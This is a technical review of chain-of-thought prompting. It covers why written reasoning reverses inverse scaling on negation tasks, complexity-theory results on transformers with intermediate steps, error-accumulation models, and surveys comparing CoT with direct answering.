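| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot, no rationale | Zero-shot with hint | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175B) | 33 | 22 | 51 | 65 |
| text-davinci-001 | 31 | 9 | 49 | 89 |
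| text-davinci-002 | 56 | 79 | 88 | 98 |
| text-davinci-003 | 71 | 80 | 86 | 98 |
| Cohere xlarge (52B) | 38 | 8 | 43 | 75 |
| Jurassic jumbo (178B) | 49 | 45 | 44 | 51 |

The reversal is clear in three families. Jurassic's "positive" curve under CoT is 49, 53 and 51 percent, which is indistinguishable from guessing. In the Text Series, the U's recovery from 31 to 71 percent may come more from better training than from scale, because the last three models are successive versions that OpenAI trained differently, and OpenAI did not publish their sizes.

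Few-shot CoT adds both demonstrations and rationales, so comparing it with the zero-shot prompt cannot separate their effects. In the appendix results, demonstrations alone lowered accuracy to 8 percent for Cohere's largest model and 9 percent for text-davinci-001, so those two models' large gains under CoT must depend on the rationales or the written steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations taught the answer format but not the rule. A model that has learned the format but still ignores the negation will be wrong more consistently. The paper's list of prompts omits the demonstrations-only condition, so it is unclear whether its demonstrations matched those in the CoT prompt.

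The hint explains the task without having the model write out steps, which is close to the condition missing from the PaLM experiment. It raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 56 to 88 percent, most of the total improvement. CoT, which also included worked examples and had the model write out the steps, added another 10 points. The older text-davinci-001 gained 18 points from the hint and another 40 with CoT.

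Every question in NeQA contains a negation, and so does every CoT demonstration. A model can therefore get full marks by answering each question as if it had no negation and then always switching to the other option. To test whether the model was responding to the negation, the researchers would have needed to include questions without one.

### Measuring the two parts

Zhang and colleagues measured the first part, question answering, by giving the models the same questions without the negation. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 44 to 47, 61 and 76 percent across its four sizes. In the Text Series, text-davinci-001 scored 88 percent, and the two later versions scored 94 and 95 percent.

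The researchers tested whether models understood negation by showing them a sentence and its negation, such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love", and asking whether the two were the same or different. Text-davinci-001 scored 51 percent, about chance, while text-davinci-002 scored 95 percent. With a stronger prompt, which first stated that negated sentences differ from the originals, the jump in accuracy appeared in an earlier model. Text-davinci-001 scored 94 percent, and the largest GPT-3 model rose from 53 to 83 percent.

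This is a weak test of understanding. The correct answer appears to always be "different", so a model that favours that word will score well, and the stronger prompt nearly states the answer. The curves are also less regular than the paper's label, "sigmoid" (S-shaped), suggests. With the weaker prompt, the three larger GPT-3 models scored 50, 22 and 53 percent, with no lasting rise.

### A formula for combining them

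A simple model shows how two improving abilities can produce a falling score. Let q be accuracy on the plain question and n the chance that the model applies the negation by switching to the other option. The model is right if it has the correct plain answer and switches, or has the wrong plain answer and fails to switch:

accuracy = nq + (1 − n)(1 − q) = 1/2 + (2n − 1)(2q − 1)/2

This assumes that n is the same whether or not the plain answer is right. Raising q by one point then changes accuracy on the negated question by 2n − 1 points, which is negative when n is below 0.5 and positive when n is above it. For example, each extra point of knowledge lowers accuracy by 0.8 points when n is 0.1 and raises it by 0.6 points when n is 0.8.

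The formula agrees with the earlier one for two-option tasks, accuracy = 1/2 + (t − d)/2. If the model knows the plain answer on a share k = 2q − 1 of the questions and guesses on the rest, it does the true task on a share t = nk of all questions and the distractor task on a share d = (1 − n)k.

The next table applies the formula to three imaginary models with plain accuracies of 55, 80 and 95 percent. Only n differs between the rows.

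| Chance of applying the negation | Small | Medium | Large | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 at every size | 46 | 26 | 14 | Inverse |
| 0.05, then 0.10, then 0.80 | 45.5 | 26 | 77 | U-shaped |
| 0.90 at every size | 54 | 74 | 86 | Positive |

In the middle row, the medium model does worse than the small one because it can answer more of the questions without the negation but still fails to apply most negations. The large model can answer even more of them and usually applies the negation, so this ability helps it. If a prompt raises n above one half for all three models, as CoT seems to do, the curve rises throughout.

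These numbers are an illustration. Appendix A of the paper contains a similar example, in which q rises in a straight line from 0.5 to 1 and accuracy on the sentence test follows an S-curve between the same values. Zhang and colleagues convert the test score s into n = (s − 0.5)/0.5, use the same formula and get a U-shaped curve. Both examples show that the explanation is possible, but not that real models work this way.

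The paper's measurements allow a rough check. The table below compares the models' actual NeQA accuracy, in percent, with the accuracy predicted from their plain-question and sentence-test scores. The "with hint" columns use the stronger sentence prompt.

| Model | Predicted, zero-shot | Observed | Predicted, with hint | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175B) | 27 | 33 | 58 | 51 |
| text-davinci-001 | 14 | 31 | 79 | 49 |
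| text-davinci-002 | 85 | 56 | 94 | 88 |
| text-davinci-003 | 93 | 71 | 93 | 86 |

The formula correctly predicts low scores before the jump and higher ones after it, but the predicted scores are often far from the actual ones. Text-davinci-002 classified negated sentences as different 95 percent of the time, which converts to n = 0.90, but its NeQA score implies that it applied the negation to only about 57 percent of the questions. Detecting a negation when asked about it is evidently easier than using it to choose an answer.

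Zhang and colleagues measured both parts without written reasoning, so they did not show directly that CoT raises n. If q stayed at 0.76 for the largest GPT-3 model, its scores imply that n rose from 0.17 with the zero-shot prompt to 0.79 with CoT, but CoT could have changed q as well. In its rationales, the model writes down its answer to the plain question, so researchers could measure q and n from the outputs, but the paper reports only final accuracy.

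### Evidence from other versions of the task

Some of the questions left out of the main analysis provide another test of the explanation. GPT-3 improved little with scale on the plain questions from two of the sources, GoogleRE and SQuAD. If the explanation is right, its scores on the negated versions should not fall much, because q hardly changes. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern, and it supports the explanation better than the main result does because they had not selected these questions for rising scores.

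They also varied how often models saw negation in training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on sentences labelled as positive or negative, adding "This does suggest it is good" or "bad" to most of them and "This does not suggest it is good" or "bad" to a small share. After one pass through the data, accuracy on negated statements fell with model size when 0.01 percent of the sentences contained the negation, followed a U-shaped curve at 0.1 percent, and rose at 1 percent. After three passes, the curve was U-shaped at 0.01 percent and rose at 0.1 percent. Accuracy on the plain statements rose with model size in every case.

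Unlike the comparison of prompts, this experiment directly changes a possible cause. It suggests that models learn the common pattern before the rare exception, and that this shift happens earlier with more examples or more training. The models were small and the sentences artificial, so the percentages would not carry over to a large model trained on ordinary text.

The form of the negation matters too. GPT-3 showed no clear inverse scaling when the negation was a prefix such as "un-" or a modal verb such as "cannot". Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because these forms replace a word instead of adding a separate "not". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or with "not". A single value of n for "negation" therefore averages over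 forms that models handle differently.

### Writing out the expected value

The idea also applies to Hindsight Neglect, where the bettor in the final question won a bet that was not worth taking. The model can read the outcome directly from the prompt, but it has to calculate the expected value from the odds, a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of earning $5:

0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −47.00 + 0.30 = −46.70

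A model that answers directly has to work out the expected value internally. If it writes the sum first, −46.70 is part of its input when it answers, and it only has to recognise that a negative expected value means a bad bet. Small arithmetic errors would rarely matter, because only the sign counts. PaLM 62B's accuracy rose from 61 to 91 percent when its demonstration included a rationale. This fits the explanation, although the scores do not measure how often the model wrote the correct sum.

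The intermediate step plays a different role in the two tasks. In NeQA, the distractor's answer is useful because the model can find it first and then switch. In Hindsight Neglect, the outcome of the bet is irrelevant, and the written step gives the model a better basis for its decision. McKenzie and colleagues cover both cases by defining a distractor as either a step within the true task or merely a similar task.

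Several other prize tasks have a useful intermediate step. In Repetitive Algebra, the model can solve −11 = c − 50 by adding 50 to both sides. To round 93786.33378597 to two significant figures, it can pick out the leading digits 9 and 3, see that the next digit is 7, and round up to 94000. In Modus Tollens, it can suppose that John has a pet, infer that he has a dog, and find that this contradicts the prompt. In Into the Unknown, it can check each option against the facts given, and in Pattern Match Suppression, it can name the expected symbol and choose the other one.

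Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and Prompt Injection have no step of this kind. There is nothing to work out, so written reasoning can only restate the instruction. Redefine mostly requires looking up the new definition, with at most a short step after that.

The PaLM 540B results from Wei and colleagues only partly fit the idea that CoT helps tasks with a useful intermediate step and does little for the rest. Adding a rationale made almost no difference on Resisting Correction, as expected, but it helped on Memo Trap, perhaps because restating the instruction placed the required word closer to the answer. Accuracy fell on Sig Figs and Repetitive Algebra, although both have an obvious step. Even when a useful step exists, the model may carry it out incorrectly or give an answer that doesn't follow from it.

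### Negation in newer models

Newer models still make this mistake. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, call it "negation blindness" when a model understands the plain question but misses how a negation changes its meaning. They, too, argue that tests should distinguish this error from not knowing the answer.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, and compared the probabilities each model gave to two possible next words, with no written reasoning beforehand. The models preferred the right word on 92 to 97 percent of the plain prompts and 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones. The formula puts n between about 0.45 and 0.59, close to the point where extra knowledge makes no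 difference.

The negation nevertheless shifted the probabilities in the right direction in 95 to 98 percent of pairs, but often not far enough to change the answer. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. In the later layers, attention favoured words associated with the plain prompt. Disabling it in those layers raised accuracy on negated prompts from 45 to 66 percent in Mistral-7B and from 51 to 68 percent in Llama 3.1. These gains are somewhat inflated because they come from the best cut-off layer for each model.

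The U shape also appears during the training of a single model. When Zhou and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose and levelled off. These versions have the same number of parameters and differ only in the amount of training, so the comparison avoids the differences between models that complicate the Text Series result.

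Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked questions without answer options, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They measured how often a model that answered the plain question correctly changed its answer when the question was negated. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 48.0 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the rate rose with size, from 39.1 percent at 4 billion parameters to 47.4 at 12 billion and 62.6 at 27 billion. Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, also found that larger models may handle negation better, and that accuracy was higher in English than in Czech or German.

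Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. This is a problem for the formula, which assumes that n does not depend on what the model knows. If q is 0.8 and the model applies the negation to half of all questions, the formula gives an accuracy of 50 percent. But if the model applies it to 40 percent of the questions it knows and 90 percent of the others, accuracy drops to 34 percent, even though the overall rate is still one half. This may be one reason the formula predicted higher scores than text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 achieved.

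Neither of the 2026 experiments compares direct answering with CoT, so they don't show how much written reasoning would help these models. Repeating NeQA's zero-shot condition on the strongest models is now difficult. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off. When they told 29 open-weight models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time.

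## Theory: what written steps can add and what they can cost

On NeQA and Hindsight Neglect, writing down an intermediate result gives a model something useful to read before it answers. More generally, theorists have proposed that written steps may let a model do more computation in sequence, or combine facts that never appeared together in its training data. Each step is also another chance to make a mistake, so a long chain can do worse than a short one.

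### Computation in sequence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on all positions in the text at once, so an operation that needs the result of another usually has to happen in a later layer. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel but adds no layers. When the model writes a token and then takes it as input, it gets another pass through the whole stack.

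Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE. The first move rotates the first three cups one place to the left, which gives BCADE. The second rotates the last three the same way, which gives BCDEA, and the third rotates the first three again, which gives CDBEA. A model that writes down the order after each move has to apply only one move at a time, whereas a model that answers directly has to combine all the moves within a fixed number of layers, however long the list of moves is.

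Theorists make this precise by comparing a transformer with a circuit, a network of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, which measures how much work must happen in sequence. Theorists also sort problems into complexity classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length n. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of n.

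- AC⁰: circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, built from AND, OR and NOT gates that can read any number of inputs.
- TC⁰: the same, plus majority gates, which check whether most of their inputs are 1 and so allow counting.
- NC¹: circuits whose gates read at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of n.
- L: problems a computer can solve with an amount of working memory that grows with the logarithm of n.
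- NL: the same amount of memory, for an idealised machine that can guess the right choice at each point.
- P: problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Each class contains the ones before it. Earlier work had placed transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, and in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how far written steps move them up this list.

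| Number of written steps | What a transformer can compute | Example | Steps are necessary if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Taking a majority vote | – |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L | No known problem where they help | – |
| Proportional to n | At least everything a finite-state machine can | Tracking the cups | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Proportional to n² | Adds searches through a network | Is there a one-way route from X to Y? | TC⁰ ≠ NL |
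| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Solving linear equations | TC⁰ ≠ P |

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and updates its state once for each symbol it reads. Merrill and Sabharwal showed what steps add by having each written token carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Their construction needs an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network normalises its numbers. The limits on what transformers can do hold without those changes, but they assume that numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text length.

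Guhao Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic and systems of equations in which numbers wrap around after a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. They proved that, assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a fixed-depth transformer can't answer these problems directly at every size unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the problem size. A transformer of constant size can solve them by writing out the derivation. In their experiments, small transformers failed to learn the direct answers but learned the step-by-step solutions.

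*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes a transformer whose precision stays constant regardless of input length. Without written steps, it can only solve problems in AC⁰. With T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, provided its internal vectors grow slightly with the input. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes written steps as letting a transformer solve problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

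Under the constant-precision result, the gap between models with and without written steps does not depend on any conjecture. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. With written steps, a model can go through the string and write down after each digit whether the count so far is odd or even.

With logarithmic precision, the need for written steps still depends on unproved separations between complexity classes. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) described proving that some explicit problem lies outside TC⁰ as a central open problem. No proof seems to have appeared since, although AI systems settled several related questions that autumn. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from October, includes a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic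 memory, but none of its theoretical computer science entries separates TC⁰ from NC¹. Whether L, NL and P differ also appears to be open.

Most theorists expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to be different, but widely held conjectures can turn out to be false. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long certain search problems take. If TC⁰ equaled NC¹, transformers could in principle track the cups without written steps, but the results on what they can do with written steps would still hold.

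These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does on problems like the one with the cups, using the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. They trained small transformers on sequences of 8 to 128 moves. Models that wrote the running result after every move solved every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those steps. Models without written steps did well only on short sequences, though adding layers extended the length they could handle.

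He and colleagues also proved that replacing the written steps with text that does not depend on their content, such as filler tokens, lowers accuracy to the best level a fixed-depth circuit can reach, which they put at chance for this set of rearrangements. With logarithmic precision, the chance-level result must also depend on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because the problem is one of the hardest in NC¹ and a TC⁰ circuit would solve it if the classes were equal.

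Reasoning models seem to gain from longer text in the way this account suggests. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models effectively use about as many layers as the models they were trained from. Their improvement therefore comes from a longer context rather than deeper computation per token.

### Combining facts learned separately

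Written steps can also help when the calculation is short. In *Why Think Step by Step?*, Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman (2023) observe that people usually learn about things that occur close together. One text may describe A with B, and another B with C, while no text covers A and C together. They argue that reasoning helps when the training data consist of such overlapping local neighbourhoods.

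Let A be a storm overnight, B a flooded road and C a late school bus. The road floods on 90 percent of stormy nights and 20 percent of calm ones. The bus is late on 80 percent of days when the road is flooded and 10 percent of other days. If the storm affects the bus only through the road, the chance of a late bus after a storm is

P(C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | B) + P(not B | A) × P(C | not B) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

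A model trained on separate texts about storms and floods, and about floods and buses, can learn all four of these numbers, although no text pairs a storm with a late bus. If asked directly whether the bus will be late on a stormy night, it may answer using the overall rate of late buses, which is 48.5 percent if half of all nights are stormy. If it first writes whether the road is flooded, each step can use a relationship it learned well in training. Over many attempts, it will write "flooded" 90 percent of the time and conclude 73 percent of the time that the bus is late.

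Prystawski and colleagues proved that reasoning through the intermediate variables reduces the error in a simple version of this problem, where the variables form a chain and the model is trained only on neighbouring pairs. They then trained a language model on artificial data from larger networks of linked variables, with only some of the variables in each sample. Intermediate steps helped only when the variables that appeared together also influenced each other strongly. Training on these local samples and then reasoning step by step also needed much less data than training on all the variables at once.

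Writing "flooded" lets the model use learned information in an order that matches its training data, but it adds no new information about the world. If storms and late buses had often appeared together in training, the direct estimate could have been just as good. The experiment shows that this mechanism can work, but because it used artificial data, it doesn't show how much of the benefit of CoT in a large model comes from this mechanism.

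### Errors that accumulate

If every step in a chain has to be right, each added step lowers the chance of success. If each step is right 98 percent of the time and errors are independent, a chain of ten steps succeeds 82 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰) and a chain of fifty succeeds 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). This assumes that the model never corrects a mistake or reaches the right answer by luck. Self-correction may be less common than it appears from reasoning traces, since one study in the survey by Hu and colleagues found that reflection during reasoning mostly confirms the first answer.

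This calculation alone would favour the shortest possible chain, but a short chain has to do more work in each step. Yuyang Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When More Is Less*, derived a best length from this trade-off. Let T be the number of operations a task needs, N the number of written steps, and M the model's ability. Each step covers T/N operations. In the simplest version of the model, it fails with probability T/(NM), so M is the number of operations at which a single step is certain to fail. Each step also carries a second risk s, which is the chance that the model sets up the wrong subproblem. Apart from a constant factor, accuracy is then

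accuracy = [(1 − T/(NM)) × (1 − s)]^N

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives the best number of steps:

N* = T/(Mx), where x solves ln(1 − x) + 1/(1 − x) = 1 − ln(1 − s)

Wu and colleagues let s rise with difficulty. If s instead stays at 0.02, x is about 0.177 and the best length is about 5.7 × T/M. That length doubles when the task needs twice as many operations and halves when the model is twice as able. The table shows accuracy in percent for three invented cases.

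| Task and model | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 operations, ability 40 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 53.4 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 3 |
| 40 operations, ability 40 | 0 | 24.0 | 29.6 | 28.5 | 23.9 | 6 |
| 20 operations, ability 80 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 2 |

In every row, accuracy eventually falls as the chain gets longer. The more able model is more accurate at every length, but its accuracy peaks at a shorter chain and drops by more points at twenty steps. The exact numbers depend on the assumption that a step's error grows in proportion to the work it contains. Wu and colleagues also extended their analysis to random errors and subtasks of unequal difficulty.

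### A limit in the attention mechanism

In the simple version of this model, a step is no more likely to fail late in the chain than early on. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that errors become more frequent as the trace grows, because attention spreads over more text and the model finds it harder to retrieve the current state. Their formula for the error rate at step d is

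error(d) = 0.02 + 0.001 × d

These are the values they fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rate starts at about 2 percent and reaches 7 percent at step 50. The chance of getting m steps right is then at most

exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1))

The chance of an error-free trace is then about 77 percent for ten steps and 10 percent for fifty, compared with 82 and 36 percent when the error rate stays at 2 percent. It drops below one half after about 22 steps instead of 34.

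Guo and colleagues tested twelve models on puzzles that require turning one arrangement into another by swapping neighbouring items. Accuracy fell below 50 percent at a depth of 19 to 31 moves, depending on the model, and they call this depth the deterministic horizon. GPT-4o solved 78 percent of puzzles at depth 10 and 34 percent at depth 30. The formula matches these figures closely, but this is weak support because its parameters come from the same accuracy curve. However, a statistical test favoured a rising error rate over a constant one.

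The evidence for attention as the cause is weaker. Guo and colleagues calculated that the total capacity of attention is far larger than the puzzles require, so they had to assume that the usable information at each step declines. They measured attention spreading out as traces grew, but this accounts for only about 11 percent of the rise in errors that their formula needs. The rest would have to come from a drop in the model's attention to the important tokens, which they did not measure separately.

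They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of optimal length. On puzzles deeper than 20 moves, accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points. They take this as a sign of an architectural limit, because they would expect a gain of at least 5 points if the model merely preferred the wrong length. They chose that threshold themselves, and Wu and colleagues made no such prediction. The test also covered only one fairly small model, which might have needed more or different training.

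A more basic problem is that deeper puzzles are harder anyway, so a fall in accuracy between depth 10 and depth 30 shows only that the model makes more errors on longer problems. To show that extended reasoning caused the failures, researchers would have to find that the model does better on the same puzzle when it reasons less. Telling the models the optimal number of moves came closest to this test and raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 points. Letting them call an exact search program raised accuracy from 17–42 percent to 76–94 percent, but this replaces the reasoning and doesn't show why it failed.

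### Do these accounts explain inverse scaling?

The need for longer computation cannot explain most of the inverse scaling results, because the prize tasks need a few short steps at most. Larger models also usually have more layers, so a shortage of sequential computation should matter less with scale. On NeQA, a hint alone brought text-davinci-002 most of the way to its CoT score, so a single pass was enough for most questions once the prompt made the rule clear.

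The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't show which short calculations a particular model has learned to do internally. Writing down −46.70 may have helped PaLM on Hindsight Neglect because PaLM hadn't learned to compute that sum internally, even though a transformer could do so in one pass.

The locality account fits better. Ordinary text often pairs a plain question with its answer and contains many examples of what "not" means, but it rarely pairs a negated multiple-choice question with the correct option. A model that first writes the answer to the plain question can then apply the negation, as in the composition formula for NeQA. In Hindsight Neglect, writing out the expected value similarly connects the odds to a judgement about the bet.

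Locality alone doesn't explain scores below chance, though. A model that has learned no link between a question and its answer should guess, so its preference for the wrong option must come from the distractor. Together, locality and the distractor suggest that a model answering directly follows a misleading association, and that written steps replace it with a series of reliable ones. This extends the theory of Prystawski and colleagues, who did not test inverse scaling. Researchers could test it by training models of several sizes on the separate associations and varying how often the misleading one appears.

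Memo Trap doesn't fit even this version well, because it has no intermediate fact to write down and the famous quotation appears whole in the training data.

Error accumulation may explain some of the losses. On Repetitive Algebra, a rationale helped PaLM at 8B and 62B but lowered accuracy at 540B. Wu and colleagues' model predicts this pattern if PaLM 540B could already solve the equations in one step, although the change in scoring may also have contributed. Accumulated errors are unlikely to fully explain the 540B model's score of 43 percent on Sig Figs with CoT. If three steps had to succeed and errors were independent, each step would have to fail about one time in four, which is a lot for finding and rounding a few digits.

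The theory also fails to predict that written steps would lower average accuracy for PaLM 1B and for the smaller models in the image experiment, because it implies that less able models should benefit from more steps. The formula could fit this result if s depended on the model's ability as well as the task, since a high enough s could make direct answering the best choice for a weak model. The attention account has little bearing on the prize tasks, because their reasoning is far shorter than 19 steps.

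### Predictions about harm

The computational account predicts large gains on problems with many dependent steps and small ones on questions that need only recall. It does not explain why written steps would lower accuracy, since a suitably trained transformer could ignore them. Any consistent harm must therefore come from how models learn or use the steps.

According to the locality account, reasoning should help little when the training data already connect the question directly to the answer, and it could hurt when the written steps leave out something that matters. For example, if storms delay buses by bringing down trees as well as by flooding the road, a chain that includes only the flooding will underestimate the delay. Tasks that depend on many cues at once, or on cues that are hard to put into words, would be good places to look for this effect.

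Wu and colleagues' model predicts that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, with the peak at longer reasoning for harder problems and at shorter reasoning for more able models. Accuracy would therefore suffer most when a strong model is forced to reason at length about an easy question. Guo and colleagues predict a steep decline in accuracy on problems that require exact tracking over dozens of steps, and little improvement from fine-tuning or from prompts that encourage longer reasoning. They make no such prediction for open-ended writing or short arithmetic problems. Their account would not explain a drop in accuracy with longer reasoning on questions that need only a step or two.

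## Surveys and paired comparisons: which kinds of task gain

If written steps help mainly by letting a model compute in sequence, they should raise accuracy most in mathematics and least on questions that need only recall. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found roughly this pattern in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a survey of published results. They searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for experiments that compared CoT with direct answering, and found 110 papers with 1,218 comparisons. They sorted the comparisons by type of task and subtracted the direct score from the CoT score in each.

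CoT added an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking a coin through a series of flips. It added 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logical reasoning. Across all the other categories, models averaged 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without.

Published results can mislead because researchers tend to try CoT where they expect it to work, and each team uses its own prompts and scoring, so Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. CoT raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but barely changed it on commonsense questions or reading comprehension. Adding demonstrations hardly changed which tasks gained.

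The gain outside mathematics and logic was small on average, but some tasks improved. The team's own runs included 182 pairings of a model with a dataset on knowledge, commonsense or everyday reasoning. CoT produced a significant gain in 59 of them after a strict correction for the number of tests. Of those 59, 26 came from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad multiple-choice exams that include mathematics. The other 33 came from the remaining 154 pairings, a rate of about one in five. Ten of the 33 involved StrategyQA, where Kojima and colleagues had found that the measured gain depended heavily on the phrase used to extract the answer.

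### The equals sign

Sprague and colleagues split MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions in the first group accounted for up to 95 percent of the total gain from CoT. On the rest, CoT and direct answering were almost equally accurate, and the team found no feature that predicted when CoT would help.

An equals sign is a convenient marker of calculation, but it can come from the model's response as well as from the question. The split therefore shows that the gains occurred where either one contained an equation, which is slightly different from showing that only mathematical questions can gain.

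The word "symbolic" is also flexible. Sprague and colleagues use it for problems that have a natural, widely accepted formal system. Multiplying 12 by 4 qualifies, but working out where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup does not. Yet they explained several of the largest gains outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks by finding a symbolic part in the task. For example, a navigation task requires counting steps, and MMLU's Moral Scenarios requires the model to combine two judgements. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results. If any task that gains can be redescribed this way, the claim becomes hard to refute.

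Some exceptions remained, including a science exam, a dataset about what speakers are committed to believing, and a task in which models output a confidence level.

### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues also looked at which part of problem-solving CoT improves. They divided it into planning, which turns the question into formal steps, and execution, which carries them out. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says a crowd has 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20 percent. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

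They had models write a plan as a Python program or, for logic problems, as a set of formulas. The model then either answered immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or handed it to an external solver. For many models and datasets, a model with a plan that answered immediately did not do nearly as well as it did with CoT, as it should have if planning were the main difficulty. Most of the gain came only when the model also worked through the plan in writing. The external solver did better still in most settings, even though plans the solver could not read were counted as wrong on open-ended questions and as random guesses on multiple-choice ones.

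This fits the theory that written steps hold intermediate results a model cannot reliably keep track of internally. The theory explains the negation results less well. On NeQA, a hint that stated the rule was enough to produce most of text-davinci-002's gain, so the model had lacked something closer to a plan. CoT can evidently help with both planning and execution, and the survey mostly covers tasks where execution is the hard part.

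### After reasoning models

The survey covers papers written before reasoning models came into wide use. Many users now get step-by-step reasoning without asking for it, which leaves less for a prompt to add. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick, Lilach Mollick and Dan Shapiro of the Wharton Generative AI Labs reported this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), after asking each question 25 times in each condition. According to Ariel and colleagues, the report found that CoT prompts still helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to dedicated reasoning models.

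Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) found similar results in *ReasonLab*, a larger controlled test of eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets. They used the same questions and answer extraction for every technique. On eight models with no reasoning mode switched on, CoT raised average accuracy from 48.3 to 52.7 percent, and four more elaborate reasoning prompts did about equally well. On four models that already reasoned, none of these five prompts changed accuracy by more than about half a percentage point.

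Switching on built-in reasoning had a larger but uneven effect. It added 12.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

The kind of task still matters when a model is built to reason without being prompted. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) compared GPT-4o with o3-mini, a reasoning model from the same company, on a varied set of reasoning tasks. The tasks that gained least, and sometimes lost, mostly involved commonsense, humour, sarcasm and causation. A comparison of two sizes of Gemini 2.0 gave a similar but less clear ranking, so tasks that benefit little from reasoning may also benefit little from scale.

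Reasoning can also help on tasks that are hardly symbolic. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that switching it on improved the labelling of fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons. On simpler sentiment tasks, it made no difference or hurt performance in 36 to 57 percent of comparisons. The choice of model can matter as much as the task. On questions about long online discussions, *LongSocialBench* (2026) found an average gain from CoT of 2.4 points across 18 models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.9 and several others gained little or got worse.

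### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Each of these gains is the score with CoT minus the score with direct answering. If a model works through a problem despite an instruction to answer directly, the direct score already includes part of the benefit of CoT. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to prevent this.

They tested two kinds of baseline. In the requested baseline, the prompt asked for the answer alone. In the forced baseline, they wrote the start of the reply themselves and let the model add at most 16 tokens, which left no room for step-by-step reasoning.

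Let C be accuracy with CoT, F accuracy with forced answers, and w the share of requested answers that run past 16 tokens. Suppose the long answers are as accurate as CoT and the short ones as accurate as forced answers. Accuracy in the requested baseline is then wC + (1 − w)F, and the measured gain is

C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F)

The distortion was large for Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model in the experiment. With its reasoning mode off, it gave long answers to 79 percent of the questions from MATH-500, a selection of competition problems. CoT added 16.0 points to its forced score. The formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points over its requested score, and the actual gain was 2.7. This smaller gain understates how much written reasoning helps the model, because the model was already using it without being prompted to.

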